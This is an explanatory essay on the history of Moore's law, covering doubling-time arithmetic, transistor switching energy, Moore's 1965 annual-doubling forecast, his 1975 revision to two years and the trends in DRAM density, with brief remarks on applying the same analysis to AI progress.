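# Moore's annual doubling, its 1975 revision and the end of Dennard scaling, and what they imply for AI's rate of progress

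## Doubling times and how a transistor works

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at the American chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published it in 1965 with an interval of one year. In 1975, by then a co-founder of Intel, he lengthened the interval to two years. In the mid-2000s, the clock speed of processors nearly stopped rising after decades of fast growth, while the number of components per chip kept growing. Researchers who measure artificial intelligence (AI) now report some of their results as doubling times too, and chips are an obvious place to look for a precedent. How good a precedent they are depends on what slowed down and why.

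### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time, T, is the time it takes to double, and a quantity that starts at N₀ reaches, after t years,

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year. With a doubling time of one year, that factor is 2. With a doubling time of two years, it is √2, or about 1.41, which means growth of 41% a year rather than 50%, because the second year's growth builds on the first's. The formula T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g) converts a yearly growth rate g back into a doubling time, so growth of 50% a year corresponds to a doubling time of about 1.7 years.

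The difference between annual growth factors of 2.0 and 1.41 becomes large over a decade. If a chip starts with 1,000 components, doubling every year multiplies that number by 1,024 in ten years, to about a million. Doubling every two years multiplies it by 32, to 32,000. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi compares yearly doubling with doubling every three years over four decades. On the slower path, a buyer would then need 100 million chips to get as many transistors as one chip holds on the yearly path.

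When a quantity is the product of several factors, their yearly growth factors multiply, and the reciprocals of their doubling times add. For two factors, 1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂. According to Tuomi, the popular "18 months" version of Moore's law may come from a colleague of Moore's at Intel who combined the two-year doubling of component counts with the rise in clock speed. If the two gains simply multiply, clock speed contributes 1/1.5 − 1/2 = 1/6 of a doubling per year, or one doubling every six years.

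Charts of such growth usually have a logarithmic vertical scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. Taking logarithms of the formula above gives log₂ N = log₂ N₀ + t/T. On this scale, steady exponential growth is therefore a straight line with slope 1/T, and a longer doubling time makes the line less steep. Moore drew his 1965 forecast this way from five data points, as the lithography engineer Chris Mack recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015).

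People say that progress has slowed both when growth continues at a lower rate and when it ends, but these are different. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year for ten years, reaching 1,024. If the doubling time then lengthens to two years, the quantity reaches 32,768 by year twenty. It would have reached about 1.05 million at the original rate, or stayed at 1,024 if growth had stopped. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first decade would overshoot by a factor of 32, even though the slower decade adds about thirty times as much as the fast one did. On the logarithmic chart, slower growth appears as a line that bends but keeps rising, as component counts did after 1975. Growth that has ended appears as a flat line, and clock speed came close to that after the mid-2000s.

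Bends in the trend are harder to date than they look from these clean numbers, partly because a chip can be assigned to more than one year. Tuomi gives the example of a 16-kilobit memory chip. It dates to 1976 by first availability, but to 1983 by the year of largest shipments, which presumably reflects the lowest production cost. That seven-year gap corresponds to 128-fold growth at yearly doubling and about 11-fold growth at two-year doubling.

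A doubling time is also an average over some stretch of years. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. That is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or almost exactly two years per doubling. (Doubling every 18 months would have led to about 1.5 billion.) But the rate varied within that period. Tuomi fitted trends to Intel's processors and found a doubling time of about 22 months in the first decade, nearer 33 months after the 80386 family of the 1980s, and 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Transistor counts then jumped when Intel moved large blocks of memory onto the processor chip. A few slow years are therefore weak evidence that the long-run rate has changed.

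### The transistor as a switch

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a set of electronic components made together on one piece of silicon. Before chips, workers built most circuits by wiring separate parts together by hand on a board. The components are transistors, resistors, diodes and capacitors. Moore counted all of them, which made sense when many chips had more resistors than transistors. Later, most components were transistors, and the industry began counting only those. The two counts can differ. For example, a 16-kilobit memory chip of 1975 had somewhat more than 16,384 transistors and about as many capacitors, so it had about twice as many components as transistors.

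Processors use field-effect transistors, which are switches with no moving parts that open and close according to a voltage. MIT OpenCourseWare's *3.1 Annotated Slides*, from an introductory course, describes how they work. The manufacturer starts with silicon containing a little boron and implants phosphorus in two small regions, which gives those regions free electrons. One region is the source and the other is the drain. The gate is a conductor that sits over the gap between them, insulated from the silicon underneath by a very thin layer of silicon dioxide.

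With no voltage on the gate, nothing connects source and drain, and the switch is off. As the gate voltage rises, positive charge on the gate attracts electrons in the silicon towards the surface below it. At the threshold voltage, around 0.5 volts in the manufacturing process that the course describes, enough electrons have gathered to form a conducting channel from source to drain, and the switch is on. When the gate voltage falls back below the threshold, the channel disappears. A small unwanted current, called leakage, still flows when the switch is off because a few electrons have enough thermal energy to get across.

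The current through the channel is proportional to the channel's width divided by its length, so designers usually make the channel as short as the feature size allows. The feature size is the width of the smallest lines and gaps that a manufacturing process can print on a chip. The first integrated circuits of 1961 had lines about 25 micrometres wide, and a memory chip of 1975 had lines of 5 micrometres, according to Moore's *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). For scale, a human hair is 50 to 100 micrometres thick. The Computer History Museum's timeline entry *1974* puts the smallest dimensions below 0.1 micrometres by 2006.

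Shrinking a component's length and width to 0.7 of their former values halves its area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many components fit in the same space. A shrink of this size is the industry's classic step from one manufacturing process to the next, called a technology generation. Shrinking from 5 micrometres to 0.1 reduces length by a factor of 50 and area by a factor of 2,500.

### Why switching costs energy

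Processors pair the transistor above with a complementary one, which conducts when its gate voltage is low. In the simplest arrangement, both gates share one input. When the input is low, the complementary transistor connects the output wire to the supply voltage (the voltage at which the chip runs), so the wire carries a digital 1. When the input is high, the first transistor connects the wire to ground, so the wire carries a 0. While the input is constant, almost no current flows.

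Changing the output is what costs energy. The wire, together with the gates of the transistors that it feeds, stores electric charge, and its capacitance C is the amount it stores per volt. To bring the wire up to the supply voltage V, the power supply has to deliver a charge of C × V, and it delivers that charge at voltage V, so the energy it spends is

E = C × V².

When the wire returns to 0, the charge drains to ground, and by then all of the energy has turned into heat. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report by a committee of American computing experts, uses the same expression. Because the voltage is squared, halving it cuts the energy of each switch to a quarter, while halving the capacitance cuts it only to a half.

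How often the switching happens depends on the clock. A processor's circuits move in step with a regular signal, and within each cycle the signals must pass through a chain of switches and settle before the next cycle begins. Clock frequency, or clock speed, is the number of cycles per second; one gigahertz is a billion. Faster transistors settle sooner and allow a higher clock frequency, but more cycles per second also mean more switching per second, and so more heat. Power is energy per unit of time, which gives the relation in Edinboro University's *The Power Wall*, a set of course notes:

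power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency.

Doubling both the number of switching transistors and the clock frequency, with voltage and capacitance per transistor unchanged, quadruples a chip's heat from switching. Leakage current adds more heat, whether or not the transistors are switching. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) divides a chip's energy losses among transistor switching, the capacitance of the wires between transistors, and leakage.

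### What "Moore's law" counts

The term "Moore's Law", which the Computer History Museum credits to Carver Mead of Caltech in its timeline entry *1965*, has never referred to just one quantity. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore described the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. Ten years later he plotted the most complex chips in existence instead. Intel, in its *Press Kit* on the subject, describes the number of transistors as doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Kenneth Flamm writes in *Measuring Moore's Law* that the phrase has become the industry's synonym for a continuous fall in both the size and the cost of circuit elements.

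Tuomi collects three later, looser versions of Moore's law: every 18 months, the processing power of a chip doubles, computing power in general doubles, or the price of computing power halves. Moore disowned the 18-month figure, telling an interviewer, "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years." He was right about the number of components, but in his 1965 article he also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth in five years, which is equivalent to halving every 18 months.

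These quantities can change at quite different rates, even when they are all driven by shrinking transistors. The National Research Council's *Energy-Efficient Technologies for the Dismounted Soldier* (1997) reported that over nearly four decades, the number of transistors per chip rose by about eight orders of magnitude and the energy of a switching event fell by about five, while chip prices stayed in almost the same range. The number of transistors per chip therefore doubled roughly every year and a half, while switching energy took a little under two and a half years to halve.

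Density and cost can also change at different rates. According to Mack's figures in IEEE Spectrum, the area of a transistor shrank by about 25% a year in the decade to 2015, but the cost of manufacturing each unit of silicon area rose by about 10% a year. Multiplying 0.75 by 1.10 gives 0.825, so a transistor became only 17.5% cheaper each year. At those rates, its area halved every 2.4 years and its cost every 3.6 years.

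Speed is the hardest of these quantities to define. Clock frequency is easy to measure, but it doesn't determine how much work a processor does. The Intel 8088, an early PC processor, took an average of 12 clock cycles to carry out one instruction, so a chip that took one cycle would run twelve times as fast at the same frequency. Performance, the rate at which a processor gets through a standard set of programs, is therefore distinct from clock frequency, and both are distinct from components per chip and cost per component. The table below shows the main changes of rate, with a row for each quantity.

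| Quantity | Rate before | Time of change | Rate after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | doubling every year (factor of 2.0 a year) | Moore's forecast of 1975, for the end of that decade | doubling about every two years (1.41 a year) | Moore |
| Supply voltage | falling along with feature size, after a long stay at 5 volts | early 2000s | falling far more slowly | National Research Council |
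| Clock frequency | rising faster than the transistors themselves sped up | early to mid-2000s | at most doubling per decade (1.07 a year), by an industry forecast of 2009 | National Research Council |
| Performance of a single processor | over 50% a year for 16 years (above 1.5 a year) | early 2000s | much lower | National Research Council |
| Cost per transistor | falling about as fast as transistor area | about 2005 | falling about 17.5% a year, against 25% for area | IEEE Spectrum |

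## 1959 to 1965: Moore extrapolates an annual doubling

Moore wrote his 1965 article for the 35th anniversary issue of the trade magazine *Electronics*, which had asked him for a ten-year forecast of the semiconductor components industry. The integrated circuit was only about six years old, and its main customers were the armed forces. Moore wanted to persuade engineers that chips had a future. Many of them, Moore (1995) recalled in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, still thought the industry's job was to supply transistors and diodes for circuits they would design themselves.

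The article began as a 19-page internal paper at Fairchild, *The future of integrated electronics*. (The Computer History Museum dates the paper to 1964 in its timeline and 1965 in its catalogue.) According to the museum, Moore wrote it to encourage Fairchild's customers to use the most advanced chips in their new computers. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, treats the law as a tool that Moore designed to sell microchips and outcompete other firms. Moore promoted chips in the article, writing that commercial computers built with them cost less and performed better than conventional ones. Four decades later, in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), he remembered the chips of that time as too expensive for commercial systems.

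### The cheapest number of components

Moore's forecast was about the chip with the lowest cost per component, and two effects determine how many components that chip has.

A manufacturer makes many chips side by side on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, then cuts them apart and puts each one in a package. In 1965 the package cost far more than the silicon inside it. A simple circuit with twice as many components used a similar piece of silicon and the same kind of package, so the cost per component fell by nearly half.

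The other effect is yield, the share of chips that work. Mollick explains in *Establishing Moore's Law* (2006) that silicon wafers had random defects, and that a larger chip was more likely to have one in a part that mattered. One bad component can ruin a whole chip, and the price of the good chips has to cover the cost of the bad ones. Beyond some number of components, the falling yield adds more cost than the shared package saves.

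A simple model, which is an illustration and not Moore's own, shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that a chip costs K to make and package, however many components N it has, and that the yield is e^(−aN), where a is roughly the chance that any one component is defective. The cost per component in a working chip is then

cost = K / (N × e^(−aN)).

The cost per component is lowest where N × e^(−aN) is highest. The derivative of that expression is e^(−aN) × (1 − aN), which is zero at N = 1/a. If a is 0.02, the minimum is at 50 components per chip, which was Moore's estimate for 1965. Compared with that minimum, each component costs 2.2 times as much on a chip with 10 components, 1.4 times as much on a chip with 100, and five times as much on a chip with 200.

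If the manufacturer halves a, the cheapest number doubles to 100 and the lowest cost per component falls by half. This matches Moore's description of a minimum that was moving to higher numbers while the whole cost curve fell. A manufacturer can lower a by reducing the number of defects in the silicon or by making components smaller, so that each one is less likely to coincide with a defect. (The model assumes that a failed chip wastes its package too. A maker who tests chips before packaging them loses only the silicon, and the cheapest number is then somewhat above 1/a.)

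Low yield was also a common argument against chips. Moore recalled in 2006 that manufacturers were getting yields of only 10 to 20% on single transistors. Critics multiplied these yields together and concluded that, at 20%, a circuit of eight transistors would work about once in 390,000 tries (0.2⁸). In the model above, a 20% yield per component means that a is about 1.6, which puts the cheapest number of components per chip below one, so combining components would never save money.

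But the multiplication assumes that defects strike each component independently. If defects cluster, some chips have several and others have none, so more chips survive. In December 1964, Murphy, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published *Cost-size optima of monolithic integrated circuits*, which presented a cost model that allowed defect density to vary from chip to chip. The idea of a cheapest chip size was therefore in print four months before Moore's article. The critics' calculation was also out of date by 1965, when Moore reported that ordinary integrated circuits had yields comparable with those of individual transistors.

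### From 50 components to 65,000

Moore estimated that in 1965 the cost per component was lowest on chips with 50 components. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 in 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 in 1975. He wrote that the number had grown at "roughly a factor of two per year" and expected that rate to continue.

The three numbers don't quite fit a steady annual doubling. Going from 50 to 1,000 in five years takes 4.3 doublings, or one every 14 months, while going from 1,000 to 65,000 in the next five takes six, or one every 10 months. Taken literally, Moore's numbers imply that growth would speed up after 1970.

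More likely, he took the numbers from two different charts. The 1,000 came from his projected cost curves, and the 65,000 came from a straight line on a logarithmic scale, running from 2⁶ = 64 components in 1965 to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 in 1975. That line passes through about 2,000 components in 1970, twice the number from the cost curves. The cost curves also imply slower growth before 1965. In his 1995 account, Moore put the cheapest number of components in 1962 at about ten, and going from 10 to 50 in three years means doubling every 15 or 16 months. These are round numbers, so that doubling time is approximate, but the annual doubling clearly comes from the line and not from the cost estimates.

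Moore expected the rate to continue in the short term, "if not to increase". He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain", but saw no reason why it should not stay nearly constant for at least ten years. His forecast of a 1,000-component chip in 1970 depended on manufacturers being able to make such circuits in moderate quantities.

That condition matters because the curves cover only the cost of manufacturing. A chip with thousands of components also has to be designed, and few customers might want the same design. Moore suggested spreading the engineering cost over several identical items, or automating the step from logic diagram to finished chip. He acknowledged that building large systems from smaller, separately packaged chips might be cheaper.

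### Five devices from one company

The first of Moore's five points is a single transistor from 1959, and the last is a device with about sixty components that Fairchild had in its laboratory in 1965 and planned to introduce soon. Moore did not name the devices in the article, and they stayed unidentified for half a century.

Laws (2019), in *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts*, worked out which devices the points on Moore's chart probably represent. In 1967, Moore asked a colleague, Harry Sello, to prepare slides for a talk about the trend, and Sello photographed seven Fairchild devices. After Sello's death, his widow found a note from Moore with a rough sketch of seven chips. Laws, who had worked for Fairchild's British affiliate in the 1960s, recognised the part numbers and counted the components from old data sheets. Four of the first five devices matched the points on Moore's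 chart. The exception was the 1963 chip, which had 33 components, while the chart shows about 18. Laws suggests that Sello used it because he couldn't find a simpler one.

The table uses that simpler chip for 1963. The device names and counts are from EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices*. The last column starts at one component in 1959 and doubles every year.

| Year | Fairchild device | Components | Annual doubling |
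|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | single transistor | 1 | 1 |
| 1962 | Type G logic gate | 7 | 8 |
| 1963 | Type S half shift register | 18 | 16 |
| 1964 | 945 flip-flop | 34 | 32 |
| 1965 | 958 decade counter | 58 | 64 |
| 1966 (after the article) | 9300 shift register | 125 | 128 |
| 1967 (after the article) | 4500 gate array | 264 (estimate) | 256 |

Accounts differ on what the points represent. According to Mollick, Moore drew cost curves from several years of data and connected their lowest points. Moore said in 1995 that he had plotted actual devices. He reasoned that the most complex chip on the market would never have many more components than the number with the lowest cost per component, because costs rise steeply beyond it. The match with real products favours Moore's version. His reasoning is only approximately right in the simple model, where a chip with twice that number of components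 costs just 36% more per component. A manufacturer with a good reason could make such a chip, which would put a point a full year ahead of the line.

### Area, yield and heat

Most of the article's technical argument concerns whether anyone could build a chip with 65,000 components. Moore took three possible obstacles in turn.

Area was the easiest. Manufacturers were already precise enough to place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart (about 50 micrometres), or 250,000 to the square inch. At that spacing, 65,000 components need about a quarter of a square inch. Moore's forecast therefore required neither smaller components nor a new printing method such as electron beams, but it required very close packing, with no space lost to wiring. He thought this realistic because engineers were already working on stacking the wiring in several layers separated by insulating films.

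A quarter of a square inch was still very large for a chip at the time. Moore wrote that "such a large circuit can be built on a single wafer" and noted that wafers were usually an inch or more across. A one-inch wafer has room for only one square chip of that size, so a single fatal defect would waste the whole wafer.

Moore saw "no fundamental obstacle" to a yield of 100% in chip making. He had a doctorate in physical chemistry, and he contrasted chip making with chemical reactions, where thermodynamic equilibrium often limits the yield. Manufacturers had left chip yields as they were because silicon was such a small part of the cost. Raising them would take engineering effort but no new research.

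In the simple model, cost per component is lowest when the yield is 1/e, or 37%, so a manufacturer with a much better yield should add more components. For the cheapest number of components to rise from 50 to 65,000, each component's chance of being defective has to fall from 2% to about 0.0015%. Annual doubling therefore means halving that chance every year for ten years. Moore's point about thermodynamics implies that this is possible, but it gives no reason to expect a halving every year rather than every two or three.

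Heat was the third obstacle. Moore conceded that an ordinary high-speed computer would glow brightly if it were shrunk to the volume of its components alone. He gave two reasons why chips would avoid this. A chip is flat, so every source of heat is close to a cooling surface. And most of the power goes into charging the wires and other capacitances in a circuit, which are small when the circuit fits in a small area. He added that shrinking a chip's dimensions would let it run faster "for the same power per unit area". Engineers worked out the physics behind this claim in the following decade.

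Moore's first reason works well for the chip he described. If the spacing of components stays the same, a chip with more components is larger, and its surface area grows as fast as the heat it produces. But all of that heat still has to leave through one package, and Moore gave no figures for that or for any other part of his argument about heat.

### What others expected

Others in the industry also expected rapid growth. In his 2006 account, Moore describes a panel of semiconductor executives at a conference in New York in 1964. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments forecast that in about ten years the industry would make 750 million logic gates, small circuits that combine digital signals, a year. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 gates on one wafer, and Lester Hogan of Motorola predicted that a processed wafer would cost $10. The three men and three others published an article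 in IEEE Spectrum (1964) that June.

Moore later pointed out that the three forecasts made no sense together, because they implied that the industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000. At the time he had thought Haggerty the most perceptive of the three and Knowles's number ridiculous. Haggerty's forecast turned out to be far too low, and the industry reached Knowles's figure. Hogan was also roughly right, after allowing for inflation and the larger area of later wafers.

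Knowles's forecast was bolder than the one Moore made a year later. At seven components per gate, as in Fairchild's Type G, Knowles's wafer would hold about 1.75 million components, while Moore's spacing allows fewer than 200,000 on a one-inch wafer. Moore added a rate to such forecasts. He said how many components the cheapest chip would have and when, so anyone could check his forecast year by year.

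### What five points could justify

The five points fit an annual doubling closely. A least-squares line through the logarithms of the counts in the table gives a doubling time of 12.0 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10.7 to 13.7 months. Extended to 1975, the line reaches about 64,000 components. The 95% prediction interval for that year, which allows for the scatter of the points, runs from about 21,000 to 200,000. In 1975, Moore could plot a chip with about 32,000 components, which is within that interval.

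Much of this precision comes from the first point, a 1959 transistor, which is not an integrated circuit. Moore defended including it because it introduced the manufacturing technology on which chips depended. That seems reasonable, but it fixes one end of the line at exactly one component, three years before the next point. With only the four chips, the best estimate of the doubling time hardly changes, but the confidence interval widens to between 8.5 and 20 months. The prediction interval for 1975 then runs from about 2,400 components to 2 million.

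Even these intervals assume that the trend is a straight line, which four chips can't establish. From one chip to the next, the count grew by factors of 2.6, 1.9 and 1.7, which a sceptic in 1965 could have taken as a sign that growth was already slowing. The factor rose back above 2 with the chips of 1966 and 1967, but Sello chose them for a talk meant to illustrate the trend, so they are not an independent test. The choice of chip can matter as much as the trend. Around 1963, Fairchild made both the 18-component chip and the 33-component one, which differ by almost a year's growth. All of the devices came from Fairchild.

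Moore wrote in 1995 that he had not expected the extrapolation to be very precise and had mainly wanted to show that the technology had a future. His arguments about area, yield and heat supported that broader claim by giving physical reasons to think that a chip a thousand times as complex was possible, but his only basis for the 1975 date was the fitted line.

The pace also depended on chip makers' decisions, and Moore was in a position to know what one leading company planned. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology paid $43.50 each for a trial order of 100 Type G chips in February 1962, according to EEJournal. By 1965 its programme to build the Apollo guidance computer had bought some 200,000 of them at an average of $20 to $30. In 1964, Robert Noyce, Moore's colleague at Fairchild, decided to sell the company's simplest chips for less than they cost to make. As Walter Isaacson recounts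 in the Computer History Museum's *Core 2015* (2015), Noyce expected low prices to bring in orders, and the larger volume to bring down costs. In the same publication, the historian David Brock finds little evidence that Moore's article attracted much attention in 1965. Chip makers later treated the doubling as a target, but a wish to keep up with the forecast can hardly explain why component counts followed it in the first years after the article.

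## 1975: Moore lengthens the doubling time to two years

In 1975, Moore reviewed his ten-year forecast in a talk at the International Electron Devices Meeting, an engineering conference. The most complex chips had stayed close to the annual doubling he projected in 1965. Doubling every year from a single transistor in 1959 meant 16 doublings by 1975, or growth of about 65,000 times. The 1965 forecast had extended the trend without explaining its rate. Moore now asked what had caused the growth and how long each cause could last, and he concluded that the rate would fall.

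### Three contributing factors

Moore split the growth into contributing factors that multiply together to give the overall rate, and he could measure two of them. The area of the most complex chips had grown about 20-fold since 1959, and manufacturers had learned to print lines a fifth as wide as those of 1961. Moore averaged the widths of the lines and the gaps between them, since both take up room. (Semiconductor Digest, a trade magazine, notes that engineers now use an equivalent measure called the half-pitch.) Density rises with the inverse square of this average, so lines and gaps a fifth as wide would fit 25 times as many components in the same area. Moore's trend line, extended back to 1959, gave an increase of about 32 times.

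Larger chips and finer lines together account for 640-fold growth (20 × 32). Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". He calculated this factor by dividing the total growth by the other two factors rather than measuring it directly, so any error in those numbers affects it.

The table converts each factor into a number of doublings and a doubling time over the 16 years.

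| Contributing factor | Growth, 1959–1975 | Doublings | Doubling time | Moore's expectation in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20 times | 4.3 | 3.7 years | same rate |
| Finer lines | about 32 times | 5.0 | 3.2 years | same rate |
| Cleverness | about 100 times | 6.6 | 2.4 years | at most another 4 times |
| All together | about 64,000 times | 16.0 | 1.0 year | about 2 years by 1980 |

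Moore correctly wrote that cleverness had contributed more than either larger chips or finer lines alone, but together those two supplied 9.3 of the 16 doublings, or 58%. Later accounts get this split wrong. Mollick credits chip size and line width with a little over two-thirds of the growth, while Tuomi credits cleverness with two-thirds.

The 1965 forecast had also come true mainly through finer lines and tighter packing, rather than through the larger chips Moore had expected. In 1965 he had allowed a quarter of a square inch of silicon for 65,000 components, which would not have required finer lines. His 1975 trend put the largest chips at 0.09 square inches in 1980. Working back at the same rate gives about 0.035 square inches for 1975, a seventh of what he had allowed.

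### Why cleverness was running out

Early chips used much of their surface for wiring and for isolating components from each other. All the components sit in the same piece of silicon, so designers have to stop current from flowing between neighbours, and early ways of doing this took up a lot of room. Engineers gradually found forms of isolation that wasted less area. They also switched many products to MOS circuits, made from field-effect transistors, which pack more tightly than earlier types. They shrank the components too, towards the smallest size that the printed lines allowed.

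Progress from better packing ends once components of the smallest printable size cover the whole surface. The newest chip on Moore's chart, a charge-coupled device (CCD) memory, was already close to that point. A CCD memory stores each bit as a packet of charge under a gate and passes the packets along a row from gate to gate. It needs no electrical contacts inside the array, so the gates can sit as close together as the printing process permits. Moore doubted that better packing alone could yield another factor of four, even in sequential memories like this one, and he took four as the limit for everything that cleverness could still add.

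He saw no such limit for the other two factors. Chip area depended on defects in the silicon, which manufacturers could keep reducing as long as doing so was profitable. The three-inch wafers of the time had room for dozens of chips of the size he expected in 1980. Engineers had already made single transistors with dimensions below a micrometre, so he expected no basic problem with line width until lines and gaps averaged a micrometre or less. Shrinking them from the 5 micrometres of 1975 to 1 would multiply density by 25, which would take about 15 years at the old rate. He thought electron beams or X-rays could print such fine lines.

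A forecaster can use the same method on any growth rate with separable causes, including AI's. It improves on extending a trend line because a forecaster who can tell which factor is about to run out can predict a slowdown before it appears in the data.

Some later accounts give another reason for the slower rate. According to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*, Moore's newer data included more microprocessors, which pack components less densely than memories. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* also points to processors. Moore's 1975 paper does not make this argument. He plotted the most complex chips of each year, which were mostly memories by then, and based the change of slope on cleverness alone.

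### From 1.7 years to two

Without further gains from cleverness, the two remaining factors give 1/T = 1/3.7 + 1/3.2, so the doubling time T is about 1.7 years, or growth of 50% a year. Moore nevertheless wrote that by the end of the decade the new slope "might approximate a doubling every two years". Over ten years, the calculated rate gives 57-fold growth, compared with 32-fold at the rate Moore forecast.

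Moore explained the difference in 1995, writing that larger chips and finer lines had contributed "more like 60 percent" of the progress on his chart, but that he hadn't trusted the data that far and had said half. Half of 16 doublings is eight, and eight doublings in 16 years is one every two years. The two-year doubling time therefore seems to come from rounding 58% down to 50%.

He also expected annual doubling to continue for another five years, until about 1980, before slowing. In simplified form, 32,000 components in 1975 would become about a million in 1980 after five annual doublings, and 5.9 million in 1985 at the slower rate. This fits the paper's statement that chips would have "several million components" within ten years.

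### How typical was the 1975 chip?

The last point on Moore's chart was a 16,384-bit CCD memory, which Tuomi identifies as the Intel 2416. Moore counted two components per bit, or about 32,000 in total, but his three factors multiply to 64,000. Tuomi calls this a "logical hat-trick", and he is right that the numbers don't match. With 32,768 components, the total is 15 doublings, or one every 13 months, and cleverness accounts for a factor of 51 rather than 100. This doesn't affect the forecast, which depends on the growth of chip area and the shrinking of lines, not on the component count.

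The chip was not typical of what customers were buying. According to Tuomi, it was used as a memory system for only a few months before Intel stopped making it. Intel's 8080 processor, from about the same time, had 4,500 transistors, a seventh of the CCD's component count.

Still, other chips soon reached the same number of components. Tuomi notes that Intel also introduced a 16-kilobit DRAM (dynamic random-access memory, the ordinary working memory of computers) in 1975. With a transistor and a capacitor for each bit, it had about as many components as the CCD. Mollick dates the first 16-kilobit DRAMs to 1976, so replacing the failed CCD with a successful DRAM moves Moore's last data point by a year at most.

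The way Moore selected his other points is a more serious problem. His chart has no points between 1965 and 1968. In a 1979 article, which Mollick and Tuomi both discuss, he explained that hardly any product in those years came close to the complexity that manufacturing allowed. Packages had too few connections for larger circuits, and complex chips tended to be so specialised that each type sold in tiny numbers. Moore remembered discussions about how to design, make and test several hundred new types every week, in volumes of 10 to 100 each. Calculators and memory chips solved this problem. A calculator was a simple system of only about four connected chips, and memory chips were easy to design. Both sold in large enough numbers to cover their design costs.

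Mollick couldn't find exact counts for the missing years but concludes that the chips would have fallen below the line. Annual doubling therefore describes the most components that manufacturers could put on a chip, and in some years no product came near it. By 1979 Moore was labelling the curve a limit. Most of the 1977 and 1978 Intel chips he plotted against it had between a tenth and a thousandth of that limit.

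Tuomi reads Moore's 1979 article as giving a new explanation for the slowdown, the difficulty of designing useful products, in place of the end of cleverness. Moore did write that design was becoming more expensive than manufacturing, with design costs doubling every two years. But the two explanations are compatible, because the end of cleverness slows the growth of the limit on chip complexity, while design costs determine how close actual products come to that limit.

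### When the slope changed

Moore's 1975 paper contains one possible reason for the five-year delay. Cleverness could still provide up to two more doublings, which would have lasted until about 1980 at the old pace of one every 2.4 years.

In 1995 he gave a different reason. Intel had a 64-kilobit CCD memory almost ready to announce in 1975 and was working on a 256-kilobit one. By his way of counting, they would have about 130,000 and 520,000 components, enough to keep the industry on the old line until about 1979. Neither became a commercial product. Engineers had just discovered that DRAMs occasionally lost bits, and they traced the problem to alpha particles coming from the chips' packaging. A particle passing through the silicon frees enough charge to wipe out a stored bit, and CCDs are especially sensitive to this. (That sensitivity also makes them good image sensors.)

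Looking back in 1995, Moore found that growth had slowed immediately. He added that the new slope was very close to what he could have calculated from chip area and line width, which is steeper than a doubling every two years. In his 2003 conference talk, *No Exponential is Forever*, he again put the break at about 1975. In an undated interview, Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*, he said the number of transistors had doubled every 18 months for a while and the rate had fallen less quickly than he expected.

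The slowdown came about five years earlier than Moore forecast but was milder, so his two errors worked in opposite directions. Changing immediately to a doubling time of 1.7 years gives 1.9 million components in 1985, a third of what his curve implied. This calculation, which Moore didn't use, was nearly exact, since Intel had developed a one-megabit DRAM by about then, with roughly a million transistors and a million capacitors. By 1995 the errors had largely cancelled. His curve gives about 190 million components for that year, and a 64-megabit DRAM, which he expected to go on sale in 1995 or 1996, has about 134 million.

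Mollick thinks the forecast is less impressive than it looks, because Moore knew what the industry was about to produce a year or two before most people did. That knowledge helped him see that components could not be packed much more tightly. It also led to his worst error. Because of the CCD memories in Intel's laboratory, he predicted a delay before the slowdown, though his own calculation implied that it would start immediately.

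### Memories and processors to 2000

DRAMs provide the cleanest record because each generation is the same kind of product with four times the capacity. Capacity doubled 12 times between the 16-kilobit chip of 1976 and the 64-megabit chip of 1995 or 1996, or once every 19 to 20 months. Moore's two surviving factors imply a doubling every 20 or 21 months.

Mollick measured transistors per square millimetre, rather than per chip, for 43 DRAM chips sold between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. He found a doubling time of about 26 months, and a steady exponential accounted for 76% of the variation. (He also gives the rate as 31% a year, which would mean doubling every 31 months if compounded annually but is close to 26 months if compounded continuously.) Density rises more slowly than the number of transistors per chip because it excludes growth in chip area.

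Both factors that Moore expected to continue did so. In 1995 he found that line widths had stayed almost exactly on their earlier trend, while chip area had grown slightly more slowly than before. Cleverness may also have kept contributing. At Moore's rate, finer lines alone double density every 38 months, while density in Mollick's DRAM data doubled every 26 to 31 months. If both numbers are right, better memory cell designs were still increasing density, at between a fifth and a little over a third of the pace before 1975. This estimate is rough because it combines two separate sets of data, but it supports Moore's main claim that cleverness had become a minor factor.

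Economics also helped keep memory chips on schedule. The cost of making a DRAM fell quickly as production grew, so the first companies to sell a new generation could undercut later entrants. Mollick describes how American manufacturers fell behind with the 64-kilobit DRAM because they tried to include techniques meant for the 256-kilobit generation. In earlier years, their delay would have postponed the whole generation. Instead, Japanese companies upgraded their 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years ahead, and by 1983 they had three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

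Competition can't fully explain the rate, because chip area and line width had been following trends since the 1960s, before Japanese companies became important. But it helps explain why the industry kept to those trends when several of its leading firms were in trouble.

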